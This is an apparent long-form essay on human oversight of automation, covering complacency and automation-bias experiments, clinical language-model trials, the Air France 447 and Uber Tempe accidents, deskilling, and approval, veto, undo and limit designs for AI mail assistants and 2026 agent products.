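*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation badly once they get used to it. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

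After about 20 minutes of monitoring an automated routine alongside other tasks, people were much worse at noticing its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. So the participants were able to monitor the system, but they stopped doing it well when other work competed for their attention and nothing in the routine's behaviour drew them back to it. Users of a mail assistant are nearly always in that position, since they got the assistant so that they could do something else.

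A trusting personality doesn't explain the result. Lee and See describe a related experiment that used a questionnaire meant to measure people's complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency noticed 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs more research.

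### Missing what the aid misses, and doing what it says

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studies two kinds of error that people make when using automation, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. People make an *omission error* when they overlook a problem because the automation didn't alert them to it. They make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it.

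Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

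| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.92 | none to follow |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Almost a quarter of the people with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. People with the aid still did better overall. The main point in the 1999 paper's abstract is that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events for which the aid gave no message. The aid produced about eleven extra correct responses and lost about six through the two kinds of error. In an aircraft, the six lost might matter more than the eleven gained.

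On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. By Lee and See's definition they trusted it too little, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone can know a tool is fallible and still leave the checking to it.

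The aid also didn't seem to free the students to do anything else better. They steered no more accurately with it and found the task just as difficult.

### What training and a second person changed

Pilots don't usually fly airliners alone, so Skitka's group repeated the experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot had to help watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Some participants learned only that they could check the aid's instructions. Others learned that they had to, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

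The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. Neither the word "Verify" nor telling people that they had to check made a difference. Only the lesson about the two kinds of error helped. People who had it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for people with the ordinary training. But the lesson didn't reduce omission errors, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published version of the study.

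This difference makes sense because a person can check a wrong instruction, but a silent aid gives no sign that anything needs attention. Warning users that the mail assistant sometimes picks the wrong week might help them check the invitations it shows, but it would do little for a request the assistant never recognised.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend heavily on how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once, affected experts as well as beginners, and didn't go away with practice. They concluded that automation bias also affects experts and teams, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They are right that training can't eliminate the bias, but a lesson that cuts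 commission errors by a third is still worth giving.

Experience may even increase reliance. Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. The pilots may have had good reason for this, since they knew how rarely automation fails.

### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, they say that the word blames the operator when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They argue that a person is complacent only if they check less than they should, so a researcher first has to work out how much checking would have been best. Anyone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when something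 fails, even if they divide their attention perfectly.

Suppose it takes one minute to check an invitation, a check catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through wastes 60 minutes. If the assistant makes an error in a share $e$ of its invitations, checking pays when

$$e\times 0.8\times 60>1$$

which means when $e$ is above about 2.1%.

| Over 1,000 invitations | Error rate of 5% | Error rate of 1% |
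|---|---|---|
| Errors the assistant makes | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that get through if the user checks everything | 10 | 2 |
| Minutes spent on checks and errors if the user checks everything | 1,600 | 1,120 |
| Minutes spent on errors if the user checks nothing | 3,000 | 600 |

The user should check the assistant's work when its error rate is 5% but not when it is 1%, and ten errors will get through in either case. The first user caught four-fifths of the errors and the second caught none, so an experimenter who measured only the detection rate would call the second user complacent, even though both chose the policy that wasted the least time.

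The calculation doesn't justify every decision to stop checking. If a wrong invitation to an important client does as much damage as losing 300 minutes, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.4%, so the same user should check those invitations even if they don't check the rest. The damage may also fall on other people. If the user loses only 20 of the 60 minutes and colleagues lose the other 40, checking is worthwhile for the user only when the error rate is above 6.25%. At 5%, the user has no selfish reason to check, even though the office as a whole would benefit.

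Users can often do better by checking some requests than by checking all or none. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of requests are ambiguous and produce four-fifths of the errors. If the overall error rate is 1%, the rate is 3.2% for ambiguous requests, which is high enough to justify a check, and about 0.3% for the others. Checking only the ambiguous requests takes the user 250 minutes and saves 384, which shows the practical value of what Lee and See call specific trust.

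The user also has to know the error rate, and someone who never checks has few ways to find out that it has changed. An update might raise it from 1% to 5%, and the user would learn this only as colleagues turned up on the wrong days. Checking one invitation in ten would take 100 minutes over 1,000 invitations. It would turn up about four errors at the higher rate and probably one or none at the lower, so some checks are worth making for the information even when they don't pay for themselves. (They may also help the user stay able to do the job, which is a separate problem.)

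*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also tried to define the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation, then applied it to results from earlier research. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what you would expect if they were growing complacent. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That result depends on the penalties the model assigns for looking at the wrong thing, so it may not hold for other tasks.

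Moray and Inagaki's objection works better against some of the experimental results than others. A person who is steering, managing fuel and watching a reliable routine may well be right to watch the routine less. It is harder to defend the students who obeyed an instruction when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted it, since a glance at the gauge would have exposed the error. But they faced no consequences for being wrong, so even a glance may not have seemed worthwhile.

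Calling someone complacent also doesn't explain why they took the risk. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, England, where a team of track workers walked back from a job after lunch without first having the line closed to trains. They had done the same earlier that day without trouble. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, suggests asking whether people in such cases failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Someone who approves a mail assistant's invitations unread may think the assistant never gets the week wrong, or may know it does so once in a hundred times and not mind. Telling users the error rate would help only those who didn't know it.

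### Warnings that people learn to ignore

People can also ignore automation that would help them, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They attribute many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is. The mail assistant had this fault, since most of its offers were unwanted even though it was 90% accurate.

Warnings can be worth heeding even when most of them are false. When the assistant has an error rate of 1%, its invitations aren't worth checking one by one. Suppose a second program flags 90% of the wrong invitations and 10% of the right ones. Over 1,000 invitations it flags 9 that are wrong and 99 that are fine, so eleven warnings in twelve are false. Checking all 108 takes 108 minutes and saves 432, so it is worthwhile to check the flagged invitations. But a user who has dismissed eleven false warnings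 in a row will probably dismiss the next one too.

A less sensitive program might flag only 70% of the wrong invitations and 2% of the right ones. It gives about 27 warnings, of which seven are real. If the user checks every flagged invitation, the less sensitive program saves 309 minutes after subtracting the time for the checks, slightly less than the more sensitive program's 324. But if the user heeds only half of the more sensitive program's warnings, its benefit falls to 162 minutes. Assuming that people always heed the less sensitive program, it is the better choice once they ignore more than about one in twenty of the more sensitive program's warnings, but a designer who tests the two programs without people would choose the more sensitive one.

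People can be both too trusting and too sceptical of automation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, starts from the finding that operators often neglect some automated aids and rely too much on others. Recent trials with doctors have found both neglect of language models and over-reliance on them.

### Doctors with a language model at hand

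In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Some could use GPT-4, and the others had only their usual reference material. Access to the model didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

This is weaker evidence of disuse than it seems, because the comparison favours the model. A written case includes the findings that matter, which a doctor with a real patient has to uncover by deciding what to ask and examine. The size of the gap is also uncertain (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30 points).

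Later trials have been more encouraging about such advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer over them. In another, from 2026, Everett and colleagues had the AI give its opinion either before or after the physician's, and both arrangements improved diagnosis. Neither trial found that a physician with AI automatically did better than AI alone. A human check improves on the model's answers only if the person can tell which ones to change.

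Automation's errors are difficult to catch when they are plausible. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted it, and the group that got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

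All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint on the trial, nobody yet knew whether trained doctors would still be vulnerable to automation bias when they could choose whether to use the model. The trial found that they were. The lesson on commission errors made Skitka's students less vulnerable, but the trial can't show whether the course did the same for these doctors, because every participant had taken it.

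### Reasons that make a wrong answer convincing

The aid in Skitka's experiments only gave instructions. A language model can also give reasons and cite sources, which ought to help people decide when to believe it. In Lee and See's terms, people could base their trust on how the system reached its answer as well as on its past performance.

Explaining AI recommendations has had mixed results at best so far. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

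Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at how people use such evidence. They built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

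| Starting point | What the physician should do | How often, if a citation seemed to support CORA | How often, if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep their own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians were reasonable to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer and on 65.8% of the others. But the same habit made it hard for them to reject a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so part of the difference may have another cause. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support and to change their minds. The figure for how often physicians resisted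 wrong answers that seemed supported also comes from only 23 decisions.

According to the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better on this test by copying it every time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have reached 94%. They fell short mainly because they rejected correct advice 61 times. They also gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. Chanda and colleagues emphasise this second kind of error because abandoning a correct diagnosis can harm a patient, but the physicians more often erred by relying on CORA too little.

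These physicians resisted wrong advice better than Skitka's students did. They kept their correct answer about 65% of the time when CORA contradicted it, whereas the students rejected only about a third of the aid's wrong instructions. But the physicians were experts and had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and the students had to respond within ten seconds while steering. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that fluent systems are safer.

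Trials with programmers provide less complete evidence because they seldom record whether the accepted work was right. Most developers in the JetBrains trial didn't rate the assistant's suggestions as reliable, yet they responded quickly to its code, so they may have relied on a tool they didn't fully trust, as Skitka's students did. But programmers can often run automatic tests on new code, which is quicker than reading it and may catch more errors. By the earlier calculation, a check that takes ten seconds instead of a minute is worth doing even if errors are only a sixth as common.

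Office work has fewer checks of that kind, and an explanation may not provide one. Skitka's students could look at gauges that worked independently of the aid, but the user of a mail assistant often sees only what the assistant shows. If it books this Wednesday and quotes the colleague's "maybe Wednesday afternoon", the quotation is genuine and seems to support the booking, but it supports next Wednesday just as well. A user who reads only the quotation may be more confident in the wrong date than one who saw no explanation. To catch the mistake, they would have to open the message and read the line above, where the colleague mentions being away until Monday.

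## Taking back control, and losing the skill to do so

A user who notices that the assistant picked the wrong Wednesday still has to fix the mistake. If they arranged the rest of the week themselves, they know at once which meetings they can move. If the assistant has been arranging everything for a year, they may have to reread a week's messages first. They usually have time to do this, but a pilot has to take over quickly when the autopilot switches off.

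### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often badly prepared to take over from a machine. She was mainly concerned with industrial plants, and her argument has five steps.

1. Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
2. They can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens.
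3. Taking over needs more skill than routine work, because something has probably gone wrong.
4. Skill depends on practice, and the machine now does the work that used to provide it.
5. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice the operator gets. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched the automation for years may control the process like a beginner again. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment.

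Knowledge fades too, just as people forget a school subject after the exam. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience.

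Watching the machine isn't easy either. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is serious. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't know until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. To keep problems from being hidden this way, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously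 and to warn people when the systems were making unusual corrections.

Her argument is about the rare cases when a person has to step in, so it doesn't imply that automation makes things worse overall. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) observes that cockpit automation helped to avoid many common kinds of crash but caused new ones. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a later review by Strauch, who found that the ironies still applied to incidents, mainly in aviation, although flying had become safer as people learned to deal with these problems.

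The argument also matters less when someone can just stop the machine. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. Stopping is an option with a mail assistant, because the user can answer the messages tomorrow, but not with an aircraft in flight.

### What happens when the aid fails

Researchers call a supervisor "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what a system is doing and can't step in effectively. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which people chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions. They had taken in the information about as well as people working by hand, but they understood less of what it meant. The loss of understanding was greater under full automation than when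 people still made some of the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought it most likely occurred because people had gone from working things out to passively following the program's work.

Kaber and Endsley looked for ways to divide a task between people and computers that would keep people involved. They tested ten arrangements with thirty students, who had to select and remove boxes on a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The students removed the most boxes when they planned the order themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan, and fewer when the computer also helped make the plan. The most boxes reached the centre when there was no automation. This is encouraging for tools that leave the planning to people, but the task was simple and the sessions lasted only ten minutes.

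The 2014 meta-analysis behind much of the dispute over levels of automation included Endsley and Kiris's experiment. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then correlated that ranking with how people performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure always rose as automation increased, and −1 that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
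|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and make it feel easier, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The correlations behind these findings show how consistently each measure rose or fell with more automation, but not how much worse anyone performed. The results also varied between experiments, and performance after a failure fell with more automation in only five of the nine that measured it.

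The effect seemed much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One explanation is that people keep track of a situation partly by making decisions about it, as the mail assistant's user does when picking one of three meeting times. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. This is a sensible reason to be careful about letting automation choose actions, but not strong evidence of how much harm doing so causes.

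### Experiments with reactor crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report the experiment with licensed nuclear operators that they had earlier contrasted with the meta-analysis. Crews worked through realistic procedures that software automated to different degrees. Jamieson and Skraaning found that more automation raised the crews' awareness but had no clear effect on their workload or on how well they handled failures.

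Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the software had never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed, and the software kept helping the crews deal with it. There is no obvious reason why a working aid for handling faults would make people worse at handling them. They also objected that the awareness test had operators identify which readings were important rather than report their current values. The study may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when they had more automation.

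In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the software is still hard to dismiss. The experiment shows that professionals can handle plant faults just as well when they use a lot of automation, but it can't show how they would cope without the automation they had come to depend on.

Two other simulator studies give the sceptics some support. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed a 2009 study in which automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and crews had to help when systems failed. The researchers expected to find many moments when operators were out of the loop. They searched performance scores, video recordings, simulator logs and interviews, and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning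 concluded that the expected losses had not appeared. In the other study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and using the automated procedures was optional.

Results from nuclear plants are mixed. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures and found good performance and a lower workload, but also less awareness of the situation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

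Professional crews may be able to stay in the loop because they have training, colleagues and displays designed for the purpose. If so, the simulator results give little reason to expect the same of someone using a mail assistant, who has probably had no training and works alone.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure the aircraft's speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, when the wings no longer produce enough lift.

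The aircraft was still flying normally, so the pilots needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the speed readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed. It stalled within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. The captain came back after roughly a minute and a half, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

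The crew had plenty of warnings, but some were misleading. The stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the speed readings became valid again and the alarm restarted. The guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

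The BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that height, so the accident can't be explained by their having lost those skills. The BEA also pointed to the crew's surprise, poor cooperation between the pilots, and the way the cockpit presented the problem. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and recovered. The airline had begun replacing the probes but had not finished.

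### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before the crash.

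| Time before the crash | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| Next few seconds | Changed the classification repeatedly, discarding her earlier positions each time, so that it couldn't predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for a second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

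Uber had programmed the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the alert came far too late for anyone to react. An operator watching the road would have had several seconds to respond, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first among the causes, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking so that it and Uber's own driving system wouldn't interfere with each other. Uber's system wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did.

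The two accidents call for different remedies. The operator in Tempe presumably knew how to brake, so more driving practice would have helped her little. The Air France pilots were paying attention, and a device that checked where they were looking wouldn't have taught them to recognise a stall. Accident reports can't show how often people fail to take over, because investigators rarely examine the flights and drives on which people take over successfully.

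### Whether doctors lose skill

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared doctors' unaided work at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI software marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

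A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, because a doctor who misses a growth can't remove it. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjustment for differences between patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study did not randomly assign clinics to use AI, and other things may have changed too. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If this reflects a heavier workload, the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. If AI helps detection, as trials have generally shown, something other than lost skill probably lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

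Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have begun to search less carefully because the software usually pointed out adenomas. If so, they might recover quickly once they noticed this. Researchers could separate the explanations by testing the same doctors on the same recordings before and after they start using AI, and comparing them with doctors who never use it.

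### Whether beginners learn in the first place

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. The programmers had to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

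The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs most when checking code an AI wrote. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Some who asked it to explain ideas did well on the quiz, while those who had it do most of the work did badly. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable.

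A larger experiment suggests that the form of help matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A second version of the chatbot avoided giving away the answers and instead gave hints that teachers had helped design. Pupils with this version did 127% better in practice than pupils without a chatbot, and about the same on the exam.

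Both experiments concern skills that people never gained, a problem similar to the Air France pilots' lack of training. The programmers took their quiz right after a short task, so the result can't show what happens over months of work. But the evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget, because researchers in both experiments assigned the help at random.

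### Which skills to keep, and how

A skill is worth keeping if someone may need it before they could relearn it or find a person who has it, as when a pilot must recover from a stall. Skills needed to check the machine are also worth keeping, because a programmer who can't find errors can't supervise an AI that makes them. People can reasonably give up a skill if fixing a failure can wait, as with comparing calendars. But a mail assistant's user still needs to know which commitments matter, and they learn this by making some of the choices.

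Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising in a simulator if manual control is impractical. A very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should practise general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

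Practice has to include the thinking that automation normally does for people. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

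An airline that asks its pilots to fly by hand on a clear day may therefore be exercising the skills that last longest without practice. It would probably gain more from sessions where pilots also navigate and diagnose faults. Casner and colleagues compared pilots at one point in time and didn't test a training schedule, so their results don't show how many hours of practice a month are enough.

Practising on real work can also harm the people it serves. If AI helps doctors to find more growths, a clinic that switches it off every Friday gives Friday's patients worse care. The doctors could instead look for growths in recorded examinations and compare their answers with confirmed findings. This would maintain their ability to recognise growths, though not their skill in handling the camera, and it would show the clinic whether their detection was getting worse.

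The mail assistant's user needs much less practice to stay skilled. If arranging a meeting takes three minutes, doing two a week by hand adds up to about five hours a year, which is a lot of time to spend on staying good at a chore. It would be more useful to look through next week's calendar every Friday and choose the times of the important meetings. But a new office manager who has never booked a meeting without the assistant may first need to do the whole job by hand for a few weeks, to learn which colleagues never accept a nine o'clock meeting and whose "maybe" means no.

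## Designing approvals and deciding when to grant more autonomy

A user who chooses times only for important meetings still has to supervise how the assistant schedules the rest. Designers can let the user approve each action in advance, stop it during a short delay, undo it afterwards or read about it in a log. They can also set limits that the assistant can't exceed. The assistant uses its thresholds for acting and asking to decide whether to propose an action, and these methods apply to whatever it proposes.

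### Approval, veto, undo, logs and limits

Approval is the safest method if the user reads what they approve, because nothing happens until they say yes. But the work stops whenever they are busy. If a colleague needs an answer by noon and the user is in a meeting until one, the approval may come too late.

With a veto period, the assistant goes ahead unless the user objects in time. Gmail's "Undo send" is a veto period, since Gmail holds the message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. That is long enough to catch a missing attachment, which people often remember right away, but too short for the user to discover a mistake the assistant has made. A mail assistant needs a longer delay, and it should count only the time when the user is at their computer, because a user who is asleep can't object to an email queued at three in the morning.

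Undo requires nothing of the user until something goes wrong, but then it works only if they notice the mistake and the action is truly reversible. A user can delete a provisional calendar entry, but recalling a confidential file doesn't erase what a client has already read.

A log records actions after they happen, so it can't prevent a serious mistake, and it doesn't help if nobody reads it. But it is useful for finding patterns. A single budget meeting on Wednesday at 3 pm looks fine, while a log showing that nine of the last ten meetings were scheduled for the afternoon may reveal a habit the user never chose.

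Limits on spending or the number of recipients work even when the user isn't paying attention. Suppose the assistant mistakes a mailing list for a small team and prepares to invite 400 people to a meeting. A user might approve "Invite the budget group" without knowing how many people that includes, but a limit of ten recipients would stop the invitation. Limits don't catch mistakes that fall within them, such as scheduling the meeting for the wrong Wednesday.

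| Action by the mail assistant | If it is wrong | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a provisional entry in the user's calendar | The user deletes it | Undo and a log |
| Archives a newsletter | The user may miss something but can restore it | Undo and a weekly list |
| Invites the user's own team | Colleagues lose a few minutes | A veto period during working hours |
| Invites a client | The client may rearrange their day | Approval, with the client's own words on the screen |
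| Buys a train ticket for the meeting | The money may be gone | Approval and a spending limit |
| Shares the calendar outside the company | Nobody can take the information back | No permission at all |

### What the assistants of autumn 2026 do

When nobody has given it a task, a ChatGPT dot looks for ways to help. At those times, it can read the user's apps but can't send messages or change anything, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

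*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner and suggests two meals with prices. After the user picks one, the dot shows the order and waits again. Users can also write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and they must always do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

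| Assistant | What it starts unasked | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT dots | Research in connected apps, suggestions, drafts | Before sensitive actions, and wherever the user's rules require it |
| Claude Duet | A morning brief, and messages when something needs the user | Before acting on the user's behalf |
| Meta Muse | Further steps towards a goal that the user has given it | For authorisation of its plan, and before each purchase |

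The row on Duet follows Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). Muse depends more on being given a goal. Once it has one, it can fill out forms and negotiate for the user, according to a company statement quoted in Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It makes a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) adds that a separate agent called Sentinel watches for anything the user hasn't approved. Dots and Duet also have an automatic check on their actions.

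The companies differ in how much a single approval covers. A Muse user has to approve every purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Once a user approves a dot's sign-in to a website, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Someone who lets a dot sign in to a travel site on Monday to compare fares may not realise that it still has access on Thursday. The approval screen should show how long the approval lasts.

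OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. ChatGPT can ask before everything, read freely but ask before making changes, take low-risk actions without asking, or do everything without asking. It says an action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. These criteria are sensible, but the examples range from making a purchase to editing a file, so someone who edits files all day could get a lot of requests.

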